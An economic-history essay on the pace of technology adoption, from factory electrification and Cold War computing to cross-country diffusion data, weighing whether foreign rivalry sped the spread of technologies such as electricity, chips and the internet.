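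From the early 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group a shorter shaft with its own motor, a system known as group drive. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while another ran overnight, and they could put shops in separate wings that were hard to reach with a belt from the main shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of most products, so the coal savings lowered total costs by less than 1%.

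Unit drive, the next step, gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Factories could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Without belts in the way, overhead cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building, and workers had better light and less greasy dust. A fault in one motor stopped only that machine. Roofs and walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so firms could build lighter, single-storey factories where materials moved in a line from one end to the other.

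These benefits were much larger than the savings on power. In 1901, Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that factories that electrified often produced 20% to 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who chose to electrify and then reported their results, so it probably overstates the gain for an average factory. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

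Factories had to change much less to adopt steam than to adopt electricity. Devine notes that factories which switched from water to steam before 1870 kept their shafts and belts and didn't need a new layout. If a government had produced high-pressure engines thirty years earlier, British mills could have used them with few changes. Better electric motors in 1895 would have helped American factories less, since most of the gain depended on changes the owners had not yet made.

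### Why it took forty years

Crocker was describing the benefits of electric drive in 1901, but Devine concludes that unit drive didn't become its usual form until after the First World War. David and Wright attribute slow adoption before the 1920s mostly to old factories that still worked. A manufacturer with a sound building, a paid-for steam engine and machines made for belts would have had to scrap them to get the full benefit of electricity. Many manufacturers added a few motors to what they had. At least one shoe factory in Maine was still running on line shafts in 1962.

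However, Devine's figures suggest that old factories can't be the whole explanation. The capital stock of American manufacturing grew by 86% between 1899 and 1909, so at least 46% of what was in place in 1909 was less than ten years old. Some of that was inventory or new machinery in old buildings, but manufacturers had many chances to build new factories, and three quarters of their power was still not electric. In the 1920s, the capital stock grew by only 8% while output rose by 64%. Slow electrification before the war therefore seems to have been due less to a shortage of new investment than to the technology, power supply and skills available at the time.

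One problem was that most manufacturers could not yet buy cheap power from a utility. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity in factories ran on electricity the manufacturers generated themselves. An owner who needed a steam plant to make electricity had less reason to switch, and a small firm often couldn't afford one. Larger steam turbines cost much less per unit of power, which gave utilities an advantage, but a large turbine was profitable only if there were enough customers. Utilities merged their networks and looked for factories to supply during the day, when few people needed lighting. David and Wright think electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when the real price of utility power fell substantially.

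Regulation affected how quickly those networks could grow. According to David and Wright, utilities could build regional systems only after they were largely freed from regulation by town governments, and these political changes also attracted investment in the companies that ran the systems. A large power station serving many towns was presumably hard to plan while each town could set its own terms. The remedy was for states to regulate utilities as regional monopolies, which they began to do in about 1907. It is hard to say how many years earlier this could have happened.

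Toolmakers also had to redesign their lathes and drills, which they had made for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than the older direct-current motors, but nobody had a practical way to vary their speed. This mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds. In 1928, a textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

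Finally, few manufacturers knew how to redesign a factory around electric motors. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to factories and to supply the engineering and installation free of charge. Its sales department used engineers to sell higher output as part of the service. This supports Jeffrey Ding's emphasis on large numbers of ordinary engineers, although here a company provided them to sell electricity.

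The causes can't each be assigned a number of years, because they depended on one another. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign lathes before many factories wanted unit drive, and factories had less reason to want it before suitable lathes existed. Easing one bottleneck would have helped only until the next one limited progress.

### Homes and farms

Households had less to reorganise, but they had to wait for a power line to reach them. The Census Bureau's historical statistics show that about 35% of American homes had electricity in 1920 and 68% in 1930. In 1930, about 85% of nonfarm homes had it, compared with about 10% of farms. Rural lines served few customers per mile, so private utilities had little to gain from building them.

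Farms caught up after the federal government intervened. The Rural Electrification Administration, founded in 1935, made low-interest loans, mostly to cooperatives that built their own lines. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and more than three quarters by 1950. Rising farm incomes in the 1940s also helped, but the programme probably brought electricity to farms years earlier than utilities would have. The programme's main purpose was to relieve rural poverty during the Depression, so a government can speed up adoption considerably without a foreign rival.

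### David's argument and its critics

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification famous among economists with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when they were puzzled that computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity. He argued that dynamos had once been just as disappointing, and that a new system of production takes decades to replace an old one. His argument has since become a standard reason to expect a delay between an impressive technology and its economic effects.

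Electricity may not deserve so much of the credit for the 1920s. David and Wright themselves add a second cause, the end of mass immigration from Europe. More than a million people a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war stopped the flow, and new laws then kept immigration low. After 1920, an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Management was also changing. Devine's report describes how large firms run by salaried managers coordinated production more tightly, and how Ford cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4 in the early 1920s.

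Richard Langlois, an economist at the University of Connecticut, notes in his 2023 book *The Corporation and the Twentieth Century*, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), that productivity growth was spread widely across sectors. He thinks this owed more to America's tolerance for creative destruction, in which new firms and methods push out old ones, than to electrification or the car. David and Wright see the same breadth as a sign that a common technology was at work. Either cause could have affected every industry, so breadth alone can't show which explanation is right. Langlois's explanation also doesn't easily account for the timing of the growth unless Americans became much more tolerant of creative destruction after the war.

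Comparisons between industries give a better test. Crafts uses a regression by David and Wright that relates each industry's acceleration in productivity to how far it adopted unit drive. It implies that unit drive contributed 2.4 of the 5.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth in manufacturing during the 1920s. Industries with better managers may have adopted unit drive sooner, in which case some of the growth attributed to motors was due to management. Electricity still seems to have been a large cause, though much of the growth is left for Langlois and others to explain.

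Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to growth in the whole American economy between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 points a year in the 1920s. He attributes about 0.7 points of the 1920s figure to the reorganisation of factories. He assumes that reorganisation had no effect before 1919 or outside manufacturing, so his estimates could miss some of the gains in offices and shops.

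Another objection is that the analogy with later technologies is too loose. Crafts argues that computers had contributed at least as much to growth as electricity had at a similar stage, so economists had been unrealistic to expect more. He also puts the delay before a major effect on productivity at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, which suggests that the delay varies. Both figures depend on the starting date. Steam's delay would be longer if counted from the cruder engines that pumped mines before Watt. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, suggests that AI could affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, if computers are a guide.

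David's argument doesn't depend on the transition taking forty years. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, he stressed that such transitions are path-dependent. His point that replacing a power source yields much smaller gains than redesigning the work around it carries over best to AI. Whether the redesign takes ten years or forty depends on what has to change. Software can reach an office over existing networks, without the long wait for power lines, but the office still has to figure out how to reorganise its work.

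### Did foreign rivalry matter?

American electrification was mostly commercial. Edison's company promoted motors because it wanted daytime customers for its generators. In 1893, General Electric won the contract for a South Carolina textile mill with the highest bid, beating Westinghouse and Siemens & Halske, a firm with a German name. This was foreign competition of a sort, but the firms were competing for a customer. The German company AEG began in the 1880s as a licensee of Edison's patents, so the two countries that led the industry shared technology as well as competing.

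The First World War provides a rough test of whether a foreign threat sped up electrification. By Atack and Bateman's figures, the capacity of electric motors in American factories grew by about 13% a year both from 1909 to 1914 and from 1914 to 1919. The slope b of the S-curve was about 0.19 a year from 1899 to 1909 and 0.12 in each of the next two decades, with no jump in the war decade. The war could still have had a small effect, because percentage growth normally slows as a technology spreads and here it held steady. The capacity of motors running on purchased power grew slightly faster after 1914, but falling prices could plausibly explain this.

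The First World War may have encouraged factory electrification more by accident than by design. It cut off immigration and made labour expensive, which gave manufacturers a reason to get more out of each worker. The federal government was slow when it built for military reasons. A 1916 law authorised a hydroelectric plant to make nitrates for explosives, but the plant, Wilson Dam in Alabama, did not begin producing power until 1925.

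Soviet Russia had a clearer political motive for electrification. In December 1920, Lenin told the Congress of Soviets that the country was weaker than capitalism at home and abroad, and presented electrification as the way to change this. The government adopted a plan for 30 regional power stations over 10 to 15 years. Fear of the capitalist countries probably helped the plan get priority over other uses of scarce money and equipment. But the Soviet government was adopting technology that companies elsewhere had already developed for profit, and any government trying to industrialise a poor country would have wanted power stations.

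## Computers and the internet, 1945–2005

Foreign rivalry mattered much more to the early computer than to steam or electricity. Fear of the Soviet Union led the US government to pay for much of the early work, and commercial demand took over starting in the 1960s. Most American homes were not online until about ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Air defence and the first computers

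The army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic computer, as a Second World War project. It began running in late 1945. Few people expected businesses to want such machines. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten would meet everyone's needs. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing, estimates that the government accounted for roughly three quarters of the field before 1960.

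The biggest early project was SAGE, a computer system that combined radar reports so that the US Air Force could intercept Soviet bombers. IBM, which built the computers, traces the project to the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The air force opened the first control centre in 1958 and the last of 23 in 1963. SAGE cost $8 billion to $12 billion in total, whereas in 1950 the government was spending only $15 million to $20 million a year on computing. IBM earned over $500 million from SAGE, about 5% of the total. At the peak, 7,000 IBM employees worked on it, and the software ran to about a million instructions, according to the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?*.

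SAGE's clearest technical contribution was better memory. This memory came from Whirlwind, a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the navy originally wanted for a flight simulator. Existing memory was too slow or unreliable, so the Whirlwind team developed magnetic-core memory, which stores data in tiny magnetised rings. In 1951, the navy's research office planned to cut the project's yearly budget from $1.15 million to $250,000. Whirlwind survived because the air force needed it for air defence, and by 1953 it ran entirely on core memory. IBM announced two commercial computers with core memory in 1954, as History of Computer Communications recounts, and the technology remained dominant until 1973. The electronics company RCA was working on the same idea, so cancelling Whirlwind might have delayed core memory by only a year or two.

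By 1963, the organisation that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 staff, 6,000 of whom had moved to other businesses. IBM reused SAGE technology in SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed from 1964.

Business computing would still have existed without the Cold War. In November 1951, the British catering company J. Lyons was using a computer for calculations for its bakeries. Lyons had copied much of the design from Cambridge University, whose engineers had learned from the ENIAC group, so the machine drew partly on Second World War research. But the company built it to save on clerical work, without a defence contract.

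### Who bought the first chips

The integrated circuit, or chip, puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958 without government funding, although he knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. The next year, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce them. The first chips were too expensive for most private customers, and the federal government bought nearly all of them. The figures below for shipments and government shares come from History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*.

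| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share | Other buyers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | 197 |

Other estimates are lower. Bown and Wang (2024) say in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* that military and space programmes took about half of US chip production in the early 1960s, a figure closer to the government's share of all semiconductors, including single transistors. Electronics World (1965) put the military share of chip sales at about 65% in 1964, perhaps because it didn't count the space programme as military.

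Most of the government's chips went into guidance computers for the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Apollo's computer needed 200,000 Fairchild circuits, according to the Computer History Museum, and Minuteman overtook Apollo as the largest buyer by 1965. The Pentagon was willing to pay very high prices because it wanted better electronics to offset the Soviet Union's larger number of weapons, according to the policy journal American Affairs. But prices fell quickly. The Apollo team paid $43.50 each for 100 chips in February 1962 and $29.10 each for 200 more in April, the trade publication EEJournal reports. By late 1965, some circuits for industrial use cost about a dollar.

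Large orders lower costs because manufacturers learn to get more working chips out of each batch. Bown and Wang cite a study of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 in which unit costs fell by 20% every time cumulative output doubled. A rough calculation shows what this could mean for the 1960s. Buyers spent $140 million on chips between 1962 and 1965, of which only $29 million was private. At the study's learning rate, without the government's orders, chips would have cost about two thirds more in 1965. Private purchases alone would have reached $140 million in the spring of 1967, more than a year later. But private customers would have bought fewer chips at the higher prices, so the real delay would probably have been longer, perhaps several years. (The calculation counts chips by value and assumes that manufacturers wouldn't have found other ways to cut costs.)

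The start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped a computer with integrated circuits in 1964, but IBM, the largest computer company, didn't do so until 1969. This supports the view that government orders kept chip production growing while commercial buyers were still doubtful.

The government's influence then faded. By the late 1970s it bought only about a tenth of American semiconductors, and the Pentagon had trouble getting up-to-date chips because manufacturers preferred to serve the much larger commercial market. Military interest could also have slowed the technology down. Bell Labs feared that the armed forces would classify its new invention, the transistor, and told them about it only a week before announcing it to the public in 1948.

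### What ARPANET was for

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The US responded by setting up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 to prevent similar surprises. ARPA soon lost its main role in space to NASA, and in 1962 it created an office for computing research under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. President Kennedy's call for better military command systems helped get the office started. But fear of the Soviet Union influenced the research less than the funding, because ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, put scientific merit ahead of immediate military use. Licklider used the money to pursue his own interest in people working interactively with computers.

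According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997), ARPA invited companies in 1968 to bid for a network that would let computers at different sites exchange data and files. The network, ARPANET, carried its first message between two Californian research centres in October 1969.

Most people who worked on ARPANET disagree with the popular story that ARPA built it to survive a nuclear war. Press (2009), in *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability*, quotes Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, as saying that Lawrence Roberts, who managed the project, had confirmed that its purpose was resource sharing. Computers were expensive, and ARPA wanted researchers at one site to be able to use machines at another. Nuclear survival was the aim of Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who had proposed an air force network that could keep working after an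 attack. Cosell (2019), in *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared*, describes Baran's and Licklider's ideas as two separate lines of thought that led to ARPANET, and says that Baran's was easier to understand once the defence department was paying.

The network's physical layout also counts against the story. According to another message in the same discussion, nobody tried to keep the leased telephone circuits away from the few offices that formed the backbone of the telephone system, so losing a few major cities would have cut most of the circuits.

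Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director in the early 1970s, later said that ARPANET was built for military command and for control of nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Charles Herzfeld, the director who approved the network in 1966, denied this. Both could be right about their own time, since Lukasik had to defend the budget during the Vietnam War and needed military reasons to continue the project.

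Packet switching, the method behind ARPANET, didn't depend on the Cold War. It cuts messages into small blocks and sends each one separately over shared lines. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, developed it independently in 1965 to make interactive computing practical. ARPA added enough money to connect many universities.

### Personal computers and the web

Personal computers did not spread until there was a cheap processor and software that ordinary people wanted. Intel developed its 1971 microprocessor to fill a commercial order from Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker. Hobbyists could buy small computers from 1975, and in 1979 the first popular spreadsheet program gave small businesses a reason to buy one. According to the National Research Council, the graphical interfaces common on personal computers in the 1990s drew on research that ARPA, the US defence research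 agency, had funded some 30 years earlier. Faster funding in the 1960s would have done little to bring those interfaces into use sooner, because homes and small offices couldn't yet afford computers that could run them.

By the 1980s, the American chip industry was more worried about Japan than the Soviet Union. Under threat of US tariffs, Japan agreed in 1986 to limit its chip exports. Bown and Wang say that this stabilised prices, as American manufacturers had wanted, so the rivalry probably made computers more expensive in the short term. The higher prices also helped companies in South Korea and Taiwan enter the market. From 1988, the Pentagon gave $100 million a year for five years to Sematech, a research consortium of American chip companies, with mixed results.

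The internet grew out of ARPANET, but a civilian agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), paid for most of its expansion in the late 1980s. The agency's network, NSFNET, carried research and education traffic free of charge. The number of computers on the internet rose from 2,000 in 1985 to more than two million in 1993, by the NSF's figures, which means it doubled about every ten months.

The NSF's rules kept most commercial traffic off its network, so businesses had to wait for a change of policy. Stephen Wolff, who ran the programme, thought a government agency shouldn't compete with private companies once they could provide the service, and he planned to hand over the network. *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020) connects his decision to the enthusiasm for privatisation in the 1980s. Congress relaxed the rules in 1992, and the NSF closed its backbone in 1995. Foreign rivalry contributed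 to this step only through the public money that had built the network.

The web gave people outside universities a reason to connect. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, the European physics laboratory, to help scientists share information. In 1993, NSF-funded work at the University of Illinois produced Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures and text together. The figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Appendix Table A. Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010), except those for 1998, which come from an earlier Census Bureau report.

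| Year | US households with a computer | US households online |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | – |
| 1989 | 15.0% | – |
| 1993 | 22.9% | – |
| 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% |
| 1998 | 42.1% | 26.2% |
| 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| 2001 | 56.3% | 50.4% |
| 2003 | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| 2007 | – | 61.7% |
| 2009 | – | 68.7% |

The slope b of the S-curve for computers rose from about 0.14 a year in 1984–1997 to 0.20 in 1997–2001, probably because the web gave people a reason to buy a computer. For the internet, b was about 0.38 from 1997 to 2001. The internet could spread this fast because many homes already had a computer and a telephone line. About half of households with a computer were online in 1997, compared with roughly 90% in 2001. After that, few computer owners were left to connect, and growth slowed to a little over two percentage points a year.

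Household figures leave out people who used computers only outside the home. In 1984, 8.2% of households had a computer, but 18.3% of adults used one at home, school or work, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. By 1997, 47.1% of adults did.

Figures for firms are less complete. Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein found that almost 90% of American business sites with at least 100 employees had basic internet access by the end of 2000, but only about 13% used it for more advanced purposes, such as changing how they dealt with customers or suppliers. Firms could adopt email and browsing with little reorganisation, but they had to change established routines to move orders and stock control online.

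### Solow's paradox and the productivity boom

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity had grown slowly since about 1973 even though companies had bought more and more computers, a mismatch that became known as Solow's paradox.

Computers added little to growth in the early 1990s partly because they made up only about 2% of the business capital stock, by an estimate from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Steam had been in the same position before 1830. Official statistics may also have missed some benefits, such as being able to withdraw cash at night. Many firms had yet to reorganise, which was Paul David's explanation. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt later found that computers were worth more to firms that also gave their staff more training and more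 freedom to make decisions.

Productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s. Growth accountants divide the contribution of information technology (IT) into two parts. The first comes from producing IT, as chip and computer manufacturers make more computing power with the same labour and capital. The second comes from using it, as firms throughout the economy give each worker more equipment and software. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated both parts for American businesses outside farming.

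| Percentage points a year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Making IT | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

IT accounts for about half of the acceleration, with making IT and using it contributing almost equally. An earlier study by Oliner and Sichel credited IT with about two thirds of the rise between the first and second halves of the 1990s, so the share depends on the years compared.

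The "everything else" row may still include gains from computers, because this method can't separate a better-organised warehouse from other improvements. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2001 that six industries, including retail and wholesale trade, accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration. It gave much of the credit in retail to Walmart, whose competitors had to copy its methods to survive. Some of those methods depended on computers, but the pressure to adopt them came from a domestic rival.

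The boom faded after about 2004. Productivity grew more slowly at chip and computer makers, and firms added equipment more slowly. The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that produced IT or used it heavily. He suggested that the easiest gains had run out. A shop that connects its tills to its warehouse, for example, can save a great deal, but only once. Some economists attributed the slowdown to statistics that miss free online services, but most estimates of the missing value are too small to explain it.

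The boom started about 44 years after the first commercial computers, close to electricity's forty-year delay, but only 14 years after IBM's personal computer.

### Which steps rivalry brought forward

Historians rarely estimate how many years rivalry saved. The National Research Council says the benefits of federal research are difficult or even impossible to quantify, because research can take decades to reach a product and often must wait for other advances. It concludes that federal funding hastened commercialisation but didn't drive the industry by itself. Drezner (2019) argues in *Technological change and international relations* that world politics affects the pace of technological change, using the internet as one of two main examples. The last column below gives rough judgements, not historians' estimates.

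| Step | What it waited for | Likely effect of foreign rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Large interactive computers, 1950s | Reliable memory and a buyer willing to pay for development | Several years earlier |
| Cheap chips, 1960s | Large orders, so that manufacturers could learn | At least a year earlier, perhaps several |
| ARPANET, 1969 | Money and universities willing to share computers | A few years earlier |
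| Personal computer, 1970s | Microprocessors and useful software | Indirect, through cheaper chips |
| Commercial internet, 1990s | A change in NSF policy and private network companies | None directly |
| Web, 1990s | An easy browser and homes with computers | None directly |
| Productivity boom, 1995–2004 | Cheap, connected computers and reorganised firms | None visible |

These gains can't be added together, because the steps overlapped. If chips had arrived three years earlier but software had not, the personal computer might have arrived only a year earlier. The longest-lasting effect of rivalry may have been on skills. The number of American university departments in computer science and engineering rose from 6 in 1965 to 56 in 1975, and federal agencies paid for most of the research. Long after the panic over Sputnik, these departments were still training engineers for any company that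 wanted them.

The Soviet Union faced the same rivalry. It had excellent mathematicians and built its own computers in the 1950s, but in the late 1960s its leaders decided to base their main civilian computers on IBM's System/360. In 1970 they declined to fund the full version of a national computer network proposed by the scientist Viktor Glushkov. Soviet factories had little to gain from better information about their own costs, and there were no private companies to turn military electronics into products for offices and homes. Rivalry gave both governments a reason to fund early computers, but only the United States had a large commercial market that could take over from government funding.

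## Two centuries of data on rivalry and technology adoption

A single technology's history usually has several plausible explanations, and data on many technologies and countries can help choose between them. Economists have estimated when major technologies reached each country and how heavily people there used them. A political scientist and a data journalist have since used such data to test whether technology spreads faster when states are more evenly matched.

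### When technologies arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention. (In a 2008 draft they put this adoption lag at 47 years, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight.)

Records of a country's first telephone or tractor are rare, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date of arrival from how use grew later. Use tends to rise steeply after a technology arrives and then flatten out. In their model, the logarithm of use includes a term proportional to the logarithm of the years since arrival. The slope of that term is a constant divided by the years since arrival, so a steeper curve implies a more recent arrival. Suppose the constant is 1 and, after allowing for income and worldwide trends, telephone use in some country was growing by 4% a year in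 1950. Telephones would then have arrived 25 years earlier, in 1925, giving an adoption lag of 49 years from the telephone's invention in 1876.

This only works if use follows a curve of the same shape everywhere. Otherwise, a country that had a few telephones for decades before use took off would look like a late adopter. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tested this assumption on a larger set of technologies and couldn't reject it for 94% of the country–technology pairs.

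*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, gives the newest estimates. It covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years, with very large differences between technologies. The last column below converts the paper's logarithmic estimates into percentages.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use in developing economies (advanced economies = 100%) |
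|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Car | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

On their trend line, a technology introduced about 60 years after another has half the adoption lag. Extending the line to a technology introduced in 2022 gives a lag of about eight years. So AI would probably have reached most countries quickly even without US–China rivalry.

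However, the trend somewhat exaggerates the speedup. The data on 4G end in 2023, so no country could have a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that still lacked 4G are left out. Fink and colleagues also date 4G from its first commercial service but the electric car from a 1973 prototype, which gives the electric car a lag of 37 years.

### Arrival and intensity of use

A technology can arrive early in a country and still be little used there. Comin and Mestieri measured arrival and intensity of use separately by comparing countries' adoption curves. Late arrival shifts a curve to the right, and lower intensity shifts it down. Across the 25 technologies in their data, average intensity outside a group of 17 mostly rich countries was 47% of the level within it.

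Over time, poorer countries caught up in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. Comin (2016) reports that the median non-Western country used older technologies such as spindles and steamships about as intensively as Western countries did. Mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other, but the gap in intensity of use was generally wider for newer technologies.

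Average income in the richer group was 1.9 times that of the other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in technology diffusion can account for about three quarters of the increase, mostly through how late countries adopted technologies in the nineteenth century and how intensively they used them in the twentieth. If that is right, a country could get AI almost immediately and still gain little from it. A rival might also give a government a reason to adopt a technology early but do little to spread its use among the population.

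Mobile networks may be an exception to the widening gap, since the table shows higher 4G intensity in developing economies than in advanced ones. But the figures include everyone a network covers, whether or not they can afford to use it.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies don't follow the logistic S-curve once the data include how much each adopter uses them. The share of households with electricity can't exceed 100%, but electricity use per household can keep growing for decades.

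### Why rivalry might matter

These studies describe how technology spread but do not test whether foreign competition affected it. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argued in a 2016 book that it did. He uses "creative insecurity" to describe a situation in which a government has more to fear from foreign economic or military threats than from opponents at home. Such a government has a reason to support new technology even when powerful domestic groups would lose from it.

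Taylor wrote mainly about innovation. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) is the most direct test for diffusion. Milner and Solstad observe that most countries get nearly all their technology from abroad, and that governments often decide whether it gets in. Existing industries lobby for import restrictions, monopolies or prohibitive safety rules. Their theory is about when a government will refuse such requests.

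In their bargaining model, established firms offer the government political support for holding back a new technology, and consumers offer support for letting it in. The country may later get into a dispute with another state, in which the weaker side gives in unless the two are about equally strong. Defeat hurts everyone in the country, including the firms, and the new technology makes defeat less likely. A greater risk of disputes therefore gives the government more reason to support the technology and the firms less reason to fight it.

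The balance of power matters because it determines how many possible opponents are close in strength. If their strengths are spread evenly over a range and that range becomes half as wide, any given stretch of it contains twice as many opponents, so the same gain in strength changes the outcome against twice as many. Milner and Solstad conclude that governments support new technology more when power is more evenly divided.

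They also suggest that the number of powerful states affects the supply of technology. If a few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree not to share a technology, as when the US and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. If there are more powerful states, each has more reason to sell technology to its rivals' enemies.

### Measuring concentration and diffusion

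The test uses 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008, including railways, telephones, tractors, electricity and computers. The main regression has 82,567 observations, each recording the growth in one country's per-person use of one technology in one year. Milner and Solstad call this adoption, but it also captures intensity of use, so "diffusion" is a more accurate term. They drop a technology once its use begins to fall in the leading country, so that replacing telegrams with telephone calls doesn't count as technological decline.

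They measure the balance of power with an index called system concentration. If there are n states and π is a state's share of the world's power, then

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here Σπ² is the sum of the squared shares. The index is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. A state's share is the average of its shares of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. The index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period.

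### The main result and the yearly tests

Technology spread faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in the concentration of power, from 0.28 to 0.24, is associated with technology use per head growing 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, and so doubling in about 12 years instead of 16. This difference was larger than those associated with a similar change in democracy, or with war or civil war.

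The result also holds for many subsets of the data, such as the twentieth century alone or countries outside Europe. The effect is roughly the same size among the great powers as in other countries, though the margin of error for the great powers is much wider. Dropping televisions and cash machines, which have little use in a conflict, makes the effect about 20% larger. Milner and Solstad take this as support for their theory. However, televisions spread quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, when power was highly concentrated, so dropping them would strengthen the correlation even if military usefulness made no difference.

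Averaging all countries and technologies within each year leaves 188 observations. In these data, concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in worldwide diffusion. Controlling for the average level of democracy shrinks the coefficient on concentration by about a third, from −0.35 to −0.23, but the coefficient remains statistically significant.

Milner and Solstad ran Granger causality tests to find out whether concentration or diffusion changed first. These tests measure whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another that already use the second series' own past. Past concentration improved forecasts of diffusion in every version of the test, while past diffusion never significantly improved forecasts of concentration. Diffusion is therefore less likely to have driven concentration in the short run. A third factor could still have affected concentration first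 and diffusion a few years later, and Milner and Solstad acknowledge that the tests can't establish cause and effect.

### Sweden's railways

Milner and Solstad also examine how Sweden got its first railways, because a statistical relationship can't show what governments were thinking. By 1853, the Swedish parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for more than 25 years. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen had twice tried and failed to build railways with private capital in the 1840s. Large landowners feared that industrialisation would weaken them politically, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera.

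The Crimean War, in which Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire fought Russia, broke out in October 1853. Sweden's parliament met the next month and soon agreed to large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The government put a naval engineering colonel in charge and considered defence when planning the routes. Construction began in the second half of the 1850s, and by the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

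The military value of railways had been known in neighbouring Denmark for about two decades, so a new discovery can't explain the timing. The Swedish case is good evidence that a foreign threat can overcome domestic opposition. The threat worked through public money, which is one way rivalry might speed up AI. The case is weaker evidence for the theory about concentration. The index had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by the main estimate would raise growth in use by less than half a percentage point a year. The Swedes were reacting to a war between great powers, and they might have done the same if the index hadn't moved. Sweden is also a single case, and Milner and Solstad don't compare it with a country that felt threatened and still rejected railways.

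### How strong the evidence is

The main regression has 82,567 observations, but far fewer are independent. Concentration has one value a year, which about 440 observations share on average. An event such as the Great Depression could slow the spread of many technologies in many countries at once. The regression's standard errors allow for correlation between different years of one country's use of one technology, but not for shocks that hit many countries in the same year. The yearly tests avoid this problem.

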